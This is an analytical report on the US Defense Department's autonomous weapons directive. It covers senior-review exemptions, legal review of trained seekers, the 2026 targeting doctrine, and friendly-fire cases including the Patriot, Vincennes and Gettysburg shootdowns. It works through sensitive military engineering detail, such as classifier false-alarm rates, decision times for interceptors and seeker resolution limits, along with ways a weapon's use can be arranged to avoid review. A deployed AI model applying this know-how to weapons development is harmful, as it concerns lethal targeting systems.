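In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who sign at either stage can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgency and sets no expiry date. The waiver clause covers only the senior review. It doesn't mention the duties to test the weapon and review its legality, which appear elsewhere in the directive. Congress has since required notice of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

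A changed weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Turning an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one also requires review, unless an exemption applies. An order in the field can require review too, because commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption, even if the weapon itself has not been modified.

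The text does not define "substantially". Within months, interceptor drones in Ukraine faced jet-powered targets and infrared spotlights that blind pursuers. On a strict reading, adapting a US interceptor to either threat would require the under secretaries to approve it again. On a loose reading, a retrained seeker could be used in combat under an approval that officials gave for a different model. It would be sensible for the original approval to state which changes it covers.

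Outsiders can't tell how this works in practice. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* analyses the 2012 version of the directive and calls the senior review "incredibly rigorous". But the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon when reporters asked, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

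### A base-defence gun and a patrolling drone

Suppose a radar-directed gun guards an airfield where several hundred people work. In automatic mode, it fires at incoming drones and rockets unless a soldier presses a stop button. The gun selects its own targets, so it is an autonomous weapon. But it is exempt from senior review because a soldier supervises it, its targets are equipment, the base has people in it, and the exemption was written for threats such as a mass drone attack. The service records its reasons, tests the gun and obtains a legal review before fielding it.

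That answer assumes that the stop button is of some use. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon malfunctions. If the gun can reach 2 km, a drone flying straight in at 70 m/s is within range for about 29 seconds, and a rocket at 600 m/s for about three. The soldier might catch a mistake about the drone but almost certainly not one about the rocket. The directive doesn't settle whether a gun still counts as operator-supervised when the soldier has too little time to stop it. The service has a strong incentive to decide that it does, because otherwise it faces the full review.

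Small changes would also end the exemption. If the software is allowed to fire at people climbing the fence, the gun is no longer restricted to materiel targets. If the army moves the gun to guard an unstaffed radio mast, there are no personnel to defend. A crewed aircraft is a harder case, since the aircraft is equipment and the pilot is not. The directive refers readers to a separate Pentagon dictionary for the meaning of "materiel".

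Suppose an interceptor drone patrols a 10 km by 10 km area above a front line for half an hour and rams any attack drone it finds. The drone is autonomous under the directive because no operator has picked out an individual target, and "any attack drone" is a type of target, which does not count as a specific target group. The exemption for local defence does not apply because the drone is not defending a base or a crewed vehicle, and if jamming cuts the radio link, nobody is supervising it either. It therefore needs approval before development and again before fielding.

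Its developers could avoid this by changing how people use it. If an operator launches the same drone at a single radar track and it searches only for that object, it probably counts as semi-autonomous. The directive's definition includes weapons that lock on after launch, as long as tactics "maximize the probability" that the seeker sees only the targets the operator chose, but it sets no minimum probability. A typical ground-radar error is enough for a cheap interceptor's seeker to find a neighbouring drone instead. That may not matter in an empty sky, but if friendly drones are nearby, the interceptor could attack one of them.

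The drone would also be exempt from senior review if it patrolled above a base under attack, with a working link and an operator ready to call it off. The same hardware and software may therefore need six signatures or none, depending on where the drone flies and what an operator does before launch. The classification is only as reliable as the rules that keep people from using the drone in other ways.

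If the developers do go to senior review, they will probably find questions about the risk to non-targets hardest to answer. Reviewers would want to know what else flies in the square, what the seeker does when it detects an unfamiliar object, and whether the drone stops pursuing targets when its half hour ends.

### When a target group stops being a group

Many of these cases depend on what counts as a "specific target group". In a good test case from Just Security, an operator selects a tank formation as the target for a drone swarm, but the tanks scatter in the twenty minutes before the swarm arrives. The selection was valid at launch, because the directive gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group.

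One reading is that the operator selected those particular vehicles, so the swarm may follow them wherever they go. But the drones have to tell those tanks from others. At 30 km/h, a tank can travel 10 km in twenty minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. A camera may identify a tank's model but is unlikely to show whether the tank belonged to the formation. In practice the swarm would attack any tank of that model in the area, and the directive's definition expressly rules out a model of tank as a target group.

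On the opposite reading, the operator selected a group, and once the tanks scatter that group no longer exists. The drones must then turn back or request a new selection. This is safer, but it lets the enemy defend itself easily by scattering, especially if jamming blocks the request.

A better test is whether anyone kept track of the tanks. The operator's choice still picks out those vehicles if a reconnaissance drone has followed each one continuously and passes its position to the swarm, but not if nobody was watching. Another rule in the directive supports this test. Even semi-autonomous weapons must complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or else stop or get further instructions. A commander who approved an attack on tanks in one field has not obviously approved a search of 300 square kilometres.

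Just Security goes further and doubts whether anyone could hold the commander responsible if the swarm then broke the law of war. That seems too pessimistic if the commander knew that the information was twenty minutes old and launched anyway, but it is a fair worry if the commander had been told that the weapon would attack only the formation.

This problem is usually easier to handle in air defence, because a radar keeps a separate track on each drone in a raid. An operator who selects the raid has still selected the same objects after they split up. The problem returns when tracks cross or break. If a drone passes behind a hill and a different aircraft emerges, the software may give the second aircraft the drone's label, along with the operator's permission to fire. An assessor can check recorded tracks for how often labels move from one object to another.

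### What a legal review has to decide

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires a legal review, even for weapons that are exempt from senior review. The Department of Defense directive gives little detail about the legal review's content, except that it must cover all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.

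The two rules in that law that matter most here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to aim at military targets and not at civilians, so a reviewer asks whether the weapon's users can direct it at a military target and expect it to hit. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders judge this for each attack, so the reviewer also asks whether the weapon leaves anyone able to make that judgement. Both questions depend on predictability, though it isn't a separate rule, because nobody can weigh the effects of an attack without knowing roughly what the weapon will do.

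For the patrolling interceptor, distinction means telling attack drones from light aircraft and rescue helicopters. Proportionality mostly concerns wreckage, because the drone's choice of which target to ram, and when, also determines where the pieces and any unexploded warhead land. This hardly matters over farmland, but over apartment blocks an interception might kill several people to save an empty warehouse. The drone does not weigh those outcomes, so the commander has to do so in advance by deciding where and when it may operate. A reviewer could reasonably approve the drone only with such limits attached.

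Trained components are harder to review because they have no explicit rule to read. Since the early 1990s, the Harpy, an Israeli drone, has been able to find enemy radars by their emissions and destroy them. A lawyer reviewing the Harpy can ask which emissions it responds to and what civilian equipment transmits in the same way, but a lawyer reviewing a trained classifier has only test results.

Suppose a weapon's seeker mistakes one light aircraft in a thousand for an attack drone. Tests on a range closed to civil traffic would not reveal this error. The seeker would make it about once every five days beneath a route used by 200 light aircraft a day. The law of war sets no permitted error rate, and people misidentify aircraft too, so the error alone does not make the weapon unlawful. But a lawyer cannot tell from the range results alone whether using the weapon beneath that route would be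 lawful.

Retraining is a further problem because the directive requires a legal review of any "modification", though it requires a new senior review only for substantial changes. Taken literally, this means a lawyer must approve every retrained model, which would be impractical for a seeker that engineers retrain every few weeks to keep up with new decoys. Lawyers could instead approve a set of limits and the tests that each new version must pass, which the directive neither provides for nor forbids. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also wants reviews of counter-drone weapons finished within ten days of the lawyers receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be enough to examine a fixed rule, but it is not long for judging whether a set of trials resembles the places where a trained seeker will fly.

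### "Appropriate" judgment or "meaningful" control

Campaigners want governments to adopt a different standard from the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", namely "meaningful human control".

The Pentagon argues that the right amount of human involvement depends on the situation. Just Security describes a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations defended the word "appropriate" as deliberately vague for this reason. The argument is strong for air defence, where a rule that a person must approve every shot would disable the airfield's gun when the base needs it most. The same rule could be too weak for an attack on a building that planners have studied for days, because several people have time to check the evidence and one click of approval would add very little.

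Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed the reissued directive and found shortcomings similar to those of the 2012 version. It notes that the directive's definition of failure lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines as possible causes. It also notes that the new text drops "human" from "human operator", but this change is harmless because the text defines an operator as a person. Its main complaint, made jointly with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, is that the directive could make autonomous weapons easier to develop when it should control them (International Human Rights Clinic, *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*).

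Supporters of the directive partly agree about the facts. They told Breaking Defense that the longer text, with its flow chart and working group, helps developers navigate the process and adds no major new limits. That is a fault if the rules had rightly put developers off, but not if developers were avoiding useful weapons because they misunderstood the rules.

The terms "judgment" and "control" differ in substance. A commander can exercise judgment once, before launching a weapon that nobody can then recall. Control suggests that somebody can still affect what happens, or has at least set tight bounds on it. But Just Security fairly describes "meaningful human control" as just as ambiguous as the Pentagon's phrase, since "meaningful" needs as much interpreting as "appropriate" does.

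This reply works less well against the International Committee of the Red Cross, which asked for specific rules in 2021. Its proposed rules would prohibit autonomous weapons that target human beings or whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, the rules would limit the types of target, the length of time and size of area in which they may operate, and the situations in which forces may use them, for example to places without civilians. They would also require effective supervision, with a person able to step in and switch the weapon off in time.

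The airfield's gun would probably pass these rules if its stop button works. The patrolling interceptor might also pass if it hunts only military drones in airspace closed to civilians and keeps its radio link. A weapon that selects and attacks individual soldiers would fail regardless of its test results, but senior officials could approve it under the directive. The choice between the two phrases therefore matters less for most air defence than the public argument suggests. The main disagreement is over whether to rule out some weapons in advance and who decides. Under the directive, the people who decide what is "appropriate" work for the department that wants the weapon.

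Horowitz is not very worried about this. He told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he would also like Congress to pass a law on the human role in decisions to use force. His trust is most convincing where a failure would hit friendly forces. Commanders find out at once when a gun shoots down their own aircraft, but they may learn much later, or never, that a weapon has killed civilians far behind enemy lines.

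The directive includes a procedure for approving weapons that engage without an operator, so a supplier or an ally cannot rely on it to guarantee that a person will approve each attack. Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS that it "maintains" that a human operator has always been in the loop. The official may have been describing practice. Just Security knows of no report that the United States has deployed an offensive weapon that engages without an operator, though the Pentagon has not said outright that it hasn't.

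### The 2026 doctrine and the order to update the directive

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures US forces use to decide what to attack. It did not announce the change, and the latest public version dates from 2018. Bloomberg obtained the unclassified text, and NDTV carries its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

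The doctrine also warns that forces must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, that commanders are still responsible for what they attack, and that the use of AI calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which it does not supply. In response, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This could be true of current practice, at least if "AI" excludes older automation such as Phalanx, but it doesn't address a chapter about the future.

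The doctrine does not authorise any weapon. A weapon that initiates an attack while a person monitors it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and it would still need senior review unless a local-defence exemption applied. The directive does not cover software that finds and ranks targets, so commanders could let such software initiate much more of the targeting process without a senior review.

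CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat a software-run kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would close that gap. This would describe how these systems now work more accurately than the present definition does. But it would also bring far more software under the directive, probably more than a few under secretaries could examine properly, so the Pentagon would need a lighter form of review for most of it.

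The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 allowed 90 days for updating the directive, a period that ended on 3 September. It also requires a yearly review to keep the policy up to date with AI and to ensure that the systems forces adopt respect the chain of command. CSIS notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new technology can make a policy in this field outdated within six months, which is a good argument for the yearly review.

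Yearly changes could also gradually weaken the safeguards. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth warning that a rapid update could speed up fielding by shortening tests, or make commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. He asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks. He had not received a reply when NOTUS spoke to him the following week.

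No updated directive appears to have become public by 2 December 2026, three months after the deadline. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on that date, describes plans for a new command to bring the military's drone programmes together by October 2027 but does not mention a new version of the directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have revised the directive without saying so, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Because a new version could change the categories or the exemptions, anyone who classifies a weapon under the 2023 text should record the version and exemption they relied on.

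## Designing the operator's part so that supervision works

A stop button is useful only if the operator can tell when to press it. Accident investigations are the best evidence on whether operators can tell, because they record what trained crews did with real displays in the time they had. In the best-documented shootdowns of friendly or civilian aircraft, someone could have prevented the shot but lacked or misread the information showing that they should.

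### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the first of the two Patriot shootdowns of allied aircraft. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend when a US Patriot battery detected it. Its flight path met the battery software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Those criteria covered the many types in service worldwide, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have. The symbol on the battery crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them.

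The battery then tried to identify the aircraft by IFF (identification friend or foe), in which an aircraft's transponder automatically answers a radio signal, but it received no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to check it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. This may have made the codes harder to obtain, and it kept the crew from seeing the wider picture of what was flying nearby.

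The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would probably have changed enough for the software to reclassify it. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, without concentrating on how to spot false alarms. The crew launched the missile themselves, so a rule that a person must approve every shot would not have prevented this.

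In the second case, the software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as an attacking ballistic missile, and a Patriot shot it down, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the whole Patriot deployment and found weaknesses well beyond one crew. The encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". The operating protocol was largely automatic, which the panel thought suitable for a heavy missile attack, but Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, among some 41,000 coalition flights.

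Patriot did well against the missiles, with eight successful engagements and one probable success. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory nevertheless called its friendly-fire rate unacceptable. The rate was 18% of engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven engagements, or about one in 20,000 coalition flights. An operator looking at a hostile symbol needs a figure closer to the rate per engagement, although the rate per flight might reassure a pilot.

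The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, with new software, displays and training to support it. Training may have been the hardest of these to change. According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot control officers had spent 12 years training mainly on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of other aircraft. Giving these officers a veto achieves little unless the army also rebuilds those skills.

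### The Vincennes and a correct track

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the crew launched two missiles. The ship's Aegis system had recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But people in the combat information centre, the room from which a warship's crew fights, reported that it was descending and took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

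The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. It suggested that stress had led crew members to unconsciously fit the data to the attack they expected. This is plausible, but it understates the display's role. The large screens that the captain watched did not show altitude, so somebody had to read it off a smaller screen and work out from successive numbers whether the aircraft was climbing. Some later analysts also pointed out that the airliner's track number had changed and that the old number had passed to a distant US aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen data for that aircraft instead of the airliner.

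The Patriot crew believed a wrong label, while the Vincennes crew misread data that was largely right. The Patriot case alone would probably lead a designer to give people more control, and the Vincennes case alone to give them less. The Vincennes crew needed a plot of the airliner's height over the previous minute, which would have shown that it was climbing. The Patriot crew needed a warning that the battery had been unable to make one of its identification checks, and a reason to wait.

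### Friendly fire since 2024

The best-documented recent case also involves an Aegis cruiser. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for Houthi anti-ship missiles. One jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed just behind the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the navy's investigation, reports that the cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

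Several sources of information had failed or degraded by then. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF had been unreliable for weeks, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar aircraft overhead also had faults. The watch believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

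The investigators still held the captain responsible, because the information available to him, taken together, showed that the decision to fire was wrong. According to the news agency AP, they largely faulted the sailors in the combat centre as poorly trained and too reliant on technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives more weight to organisational problems, including too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning crew members speaking up when something looks wrong. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group.

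The sailors took the absence of a friendly signal as evidence that the two jets were hostile, when the equipment that should have received the signal was broken. The description "too reliant on technology" is true but imprecise, because the jets were tagged "unknown" and the sailors did not simply accept a confident label. A second person looking at the same display would probably have made the same mistake.

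Stopping also took too long. One of the aircrew radioed "Stop shooting at us", and a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had labelled a missile. Yet the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Both launches had come within about a minute, so even a prompt order might have been too late for the first jet, but such a long delay would have left the third jet unprotected. The navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software and begun 15 training initiatives. It also found that the IFF problem affected other ships.

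Two cases from 2026 are less informative. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirms that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es on 1 March, US time, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. People at first suspected a ground-based missile system, but Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, citing the Wall Street Journal's sources, says that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have shot down all three. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service still counted the losses as friendly fire in September, but no investigation findings appear to be public. The case therefore isn't evidence for or against automated ground systems.

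In February 2026, the US military fired a laser at a drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. Members of Congress said the drone belonged to the US border agency (Muntean, Skores and Dautrich, 2026, *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system*). In a joint statement, the agencies confirmed only that the military engaged a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace. According to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*, the border agency had not told the Pentagon that its aircraft would be there. A drone's shape doesn't reveal its owner, so without a list of friendly flights, a better classifier or a more careful operator might not have prevented the shot.

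### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Accident reports can't show how common it is, because investigators rarely study cases where a crew trusted the machine and nothing went wrong. Experiments can compare people's answers with and without a machine's advice, but usually under much easier conditions than real crews face.

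*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), is the best-known experiment with a military theme. About 9,000 adults in nine countries were asked to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some were offered advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-trust it, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. Responses also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. A short introduction to AI might therefore make some operators more trusting, but the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not test a training course.

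In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), participants saw a rapid series of images, decided which showed enemies and which showed civilians, and chose whether to fire in a simulated drone strike. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, most participants reversed their decisions, and overall accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The images were deliberately hard to judge, and an unsure person can reasonably defer to an adviser who seems competent. The experiment shows how easily advice can replace a person's own judgement, but it does not show how often this would happen when people have other evidence to check.

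Neither experiment can show how a trained crew behaves under fire. Training might make operators more aware of a system's weaknesses, but Patriot crews had learned to trust their system. Crews under fire fear both killing a colleague, which encourages delay, and an incoming missile, which encourages a quick shot. Fielded software gives bad advice much less often than a robot that answers at random, and an operator who has seen hundreds of correct labels may stop looking for a wrong one. Planners should not use a percentage from either study to estimate friendly-fire risk. They can get a more relevant number by testing their own crews at their own consoles.

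### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a classifier flags 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 0.5% of friendly ones. Among 2 hostile and 1,000 friendly tracks, it raises on average 1.98 correct alarms and 5 false ones. Only about 28% of its alarms are right (1.98 ÷ 6.98), even though it labels 99.5% of all tracks correctly.

The proportion depends heavily on who else is in the sky:

| Traffic | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
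|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with 500 hostile and 500 friendly tracks | 495 | 2.5 | 99.5% |
| Quiet period with 2 hostile and 1,000 friendly | 1.98 | 5 | 28% |
| Mass raid with 200 hostile and 10 friendly | 198 | 0.05 | 99.97% |

An operator who learned to trust the alarm in the trial would be badly misled in the quiet period, even though the classifier has not changed and its developers have not misreported anything. The Defense Science Board found essentially the same problem in the 2003 war, when the sky was full of friendly aircraft but crews used procedures suited to a mass raid. At this classifier's error rate, 41,000 friendly flights would produce about 205 false alarms, even if the software judged each flight only once.

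An independent check can greatly increase the share of alarms that are correct. If 95% of the wrongly flagged aircraft give a valid IFF reply and no hostile one does, the false alarms in the quiet period fall from 5 to 0.25, and about 89% of the remaining alarms are correct. If the IFF receiver then fails, that share drops back to 28% at once, though the alarms look the same. The crew therefore has to know whether a missing reply is due to the aircraft or to a fault in their own equipment.

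### Twenty tracks in sixty seconds

An operator with 60 seconds to check 20 tracks has three seconds for each, which is enough to read a label. A real check involves looking at the track's recent height and speed, sending another IFF request, and comparing the track with the list of friendly flights. If this takes 12 seconds, the operator can check only five of the 20 tracks.

The rule for firing determines what happens to those 15, but it doesn't increase how many the operator can assess. If each shot needs the operator's consent, the battery holds fire on them, and any real attackers among them get through. If the software fires unless the operator objects, it engages all 15, including any friendly aircraft.

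Software can reduce the load by removing tracks that clearly need no decision. If valid IFF replies clear 15 of the 20, the operator has time to check the other five properly. But if IFF fails, all 20 tracks return to the queue at once, so the operator has four times as many to check and has lost the most useful way of checking them. Designers should provide a large enough crew for that workload, or tell the crew in advance which tracks to leave unchecked. A second operator doubles the number of tracks checked only if the two divide the tracks between them. If both examine the same five, they may catch more errors on those, but the other 15 still go unchecked.

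### Choosing what the operator does

Requiring consent before each shot works best when targets are few, friendly aircraft are numerous and the crew has a minute or more to decide. It also suits expensive interceptors, because each request gives the operator a chance to save one. It works badly when requests arrive faster than anyone can assess them, since operators will then either miss targets or approve everything. The consent screen can help by showing, beside the approval button, the strongest evidence against the system's classification of the target, such as "aircraft is climbing" or "codes not loaded".

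A veto, as in Patriot's automatic mode, suits a mass raid, especially if no friendly aircraft are flying. The operator has to notice an error without any prompt and act before launch, or before the missile reaches its target if the weapon can abort in flight. Every member of the crew should therefore be able to call a cease-fire, and crews should practise doing so under time pressure. In the Gettysburg case, a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed the problem before anyone ordered a cease-fire.

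Commanders can make some decisions calmly before an attack. They can restrict automatic fire to a zone from which they have excluded friendly aircraft, or to targets so fast and high that no aircraft could be mistaken for them. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft. The Ministry of Defence reports that the planners who wrote the Tornado's return procedures had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account. Zones and corridors need no attention during an engagement, but they depend on everyone having the same current map, and an enemy who discovers a corridor may use it. Both also need an expiry time, so that a zone cleared yesterday doesn't stay open to automatic fire after the flight schedule changes.

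Air defence units also have a default called "weapons hold", under which they may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. It is sensible when friendly traffic is dense and attacks are rare. However, it would not necessarily have saved the Tornado, because the battery's crew believed they were defending themselves. A stricter default could require a second piece of evidence, even for self-defence, whenever a battery has lost contact with the wider network. The crew would then accept some danger themselves to protect aircraft they cannot identify, so a commander should set the rule beforehand.

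Displayed confidence can help an operator decide how to use those 12 seconds, but only if the number reflects current traffic. If developers calibrated the classifier on the trial with equal numbers of hostile and friendly tracks, the display would show about 99.5% confidence beside alarms that are right 28% of the time in the quiet period. A plain list of the evidence is often safer than one number. The list should distinguish "no reply", "unable to ask" and "reply received", and show when each item last changed. Operators also need to see the runner-up label and its confidence, because "missile 55%, friendly aircraft 45%" calls for different action from "missile 55%, bird 45%".

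Drills with seeded errors are the most direct way to build and measure the habit of checking. Instructors insert wrong labels, broken IFF and missing flight plans into otherwise normal exercises, without saying when. Airport security scanners similarly sometimes add the image of a weapon to the scan of an ordinary bag. Inserting imaginary targets into a battery that is ready to fire would be dangerous, so crews should practise on simulators or with launchers disconnected. The score also has to include correct labels that the crew wrongly rejected, because otherwise the easiest way to pass is to distrust every label.

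These choices work best together. An airfield could require consent for each shot on a normal day, and let the commander switch to a veto inside a cleared zone when a raid begins. The display would show the mode prominently, and the system would return to consent after, say, ten minutes unless the commander renewed the order. Having a second mode adds the risk that people forget which one they are in, so drills should cover that too.

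### When supervision has become nominal

A near-total acceptance rate is the most familiar warning sign, but it needs to be compared with how often the software is right. A perfect operator would accept almost every alarm in the mass raid but about 28% in the quiet period. An operator who accepted 98% in the quiet period would be approving nearly all the false alarms. An acceptance rate that stays the same as the traffic changes is therefore a stronger warning sign than a high rate alone.

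If a proper check takes 12 seconds and half of all approvals come within two, operators are skipping the check for at least half of the targets they approve. They may be taking a justified shortcut on obvious targets, so assessors should look separately at hard cases, such as tracks with conflicting evidence. If hard cases take no longer than easy ones, the operators are probably just reading the system's label. The same signs apply when people review software-generated target lists, although the pressure there comes more from the number of targets than from a shortage of time for each decision.

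Other signs don't appear in an approval log. The crew may not know that a sensor has failed, or may be unable to explain why they accepted a particular track. The veto may have gone unused for months, even in exercises that contained mistakes. The Maritime Executive's *USN Reports on Incidents During Truman's Deployment Citing Human Errors* says that people up and down the Gettysburg's chain of command failed to recognise problems or speak up about them. Instructors can test for this by giving a junior crew member the decisive information and seeing whether it reaches the person who can stop the shot.

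Seeded errors give the clearest measurement, but small samples leave a lot of doubt. A crew that catches all 20 errors in drills could still be missing as many as one in seven, at 95% confidence. If the same crew catches only half of them, nobody should count its approval as an independent safeguard when estimating the risk of a mistaken shot.

### What a check costs in interceptions

Every second spent on a check is a second in which the attacker gets closer. Some checks will also stop a shot that should have gone ahead. Commanders who object to more human involvement on these grounds are right in some situations and wrong in others, and the decision times calculated earlier for illustrative targets show roughly where the line falls:

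| Target | Time to decide | 12-second checks one operator can finish |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drone (70 m/s) | 150 seconds | 12 |
| Drone at twice that speed | 43 seconds | 3 |
| Ballistic missile at 3,000 m/s | 17 seconds | 1 |
| Ballistic missile at 4,000 m/s | 10 seconds | 0 |

For a few slow drones, a check has almost no downside. For a single missile at 3,000 m/s, a check is just possible if the operator is ready and the rest of the sequence takes less than five seconds. Against several such missiles, or one at 4,000 m/s, asking the operator to consent to each shot means losing interceptions.

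Mistaken vetoes let more attackers through. Suppose an operator catches 90% of false alarms but wrongly stops 5% of justified shots. Over ten quiet periods like the one in the example, this operator would prevent shots at about 45 friendly aircraft and let one extra attacker through. In the mass raid, the operator would let about ten extra attackers through and have less than a 5% chance of saving even one friendly aircraft. A commander might still reject the check in the quiet period if the one attacker could be carrying a chemical warhead, but should know both numbers when deciding.

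The need for speed is a weaker reason to limit human review when the urgency comes from the software's own label. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado hurried because the software had wrongly labelled it a missile. The F/A-18 appeared as a ballistic missile, the type of target that gives a crew the least time to question anything. Before allowing automatic fire at fast targets, designers therefore need to show that a slow aircraft, a broken track or two confused tracks cannot easily be classified as fast. One way is to require several consecutive radar measurements that no aircraft could produce, which a computer can check far faster than a person.

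Where even that takes too long, people can still decide beforehand whether friendly aircraft may enter the area. If the aircraft must enter, the commander has to choose between holding fire on some real missiles and accepting a known risk of shooting down one of the aircraft.

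## Planning and running the tests

A commander can accept a known risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft only if somebody has measured it. Testers usually start with cheap, controlled tests and move to expensive, realistic ones, so they find simple faults before they pay for test flights.

A hypothetical seeker in the nose of an interceptor drone can illustrate the whole sequence. It has to tell attack drones from birds and light aircraft. Mistaking an attack drone for a bird lets the drone through, mistaking a bird for a drone wastes an interceptor, and mistaking a light aircraft for a drone may kill the people on board.

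### The operating envelope and the test matrix

The testers first need a written operating envelope. It might specify that this seeker recognises propeller-driven attack drones at 100 to 800 m, by day or night, in dry weather or rain, when the ground radar's error is at most 300 m. It should also specify what the interceptor does outside those limits, such as breaking off the attack.

Simple geometry can cast doubt on part of this claim before anyone collects an image. A drone with a 2.5 m wingspan at 800 m looks as wide as a 1.25 m bird at 400 m or a 10 m light aircraft at 3.2 km. If the camera has a 60-degree field of view and its image is 1,280 pixels wide, each spans three or four pixels. The seeker would need another clue to tell them apart, such as heat or several seconds of movement, and the developers should either name it or claim a shorter range.

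Writing down the envelope doesn't show whether the seeker works, but it stops developers from changing the claim to fit the results. An assessor should ask for every dated version of the envelope. If the interceptor performs poorly in rain, developers can honestly remove rain from the envelope, provided they tell users that the interceptor is only for fair weather.

Testers then turn the envelope into a test matrix, in which each cell is one combination of conditions. Every added condition multiplies the number of cells:

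| Condition | Settings | Cells so far |
|---|---|---|
| Object | attack drone, bird, light aircraft | 3 |
| Background | clear sky, cloud, ground | 9 |
| Distance | near, far | 18 |
| Light | day, low sun, night | 54 |
| Viewing angle | front, side, rear | 162 |
| Weather | dry, rain | 324 |
| Radar position | accurate, 300 m off | 648 |

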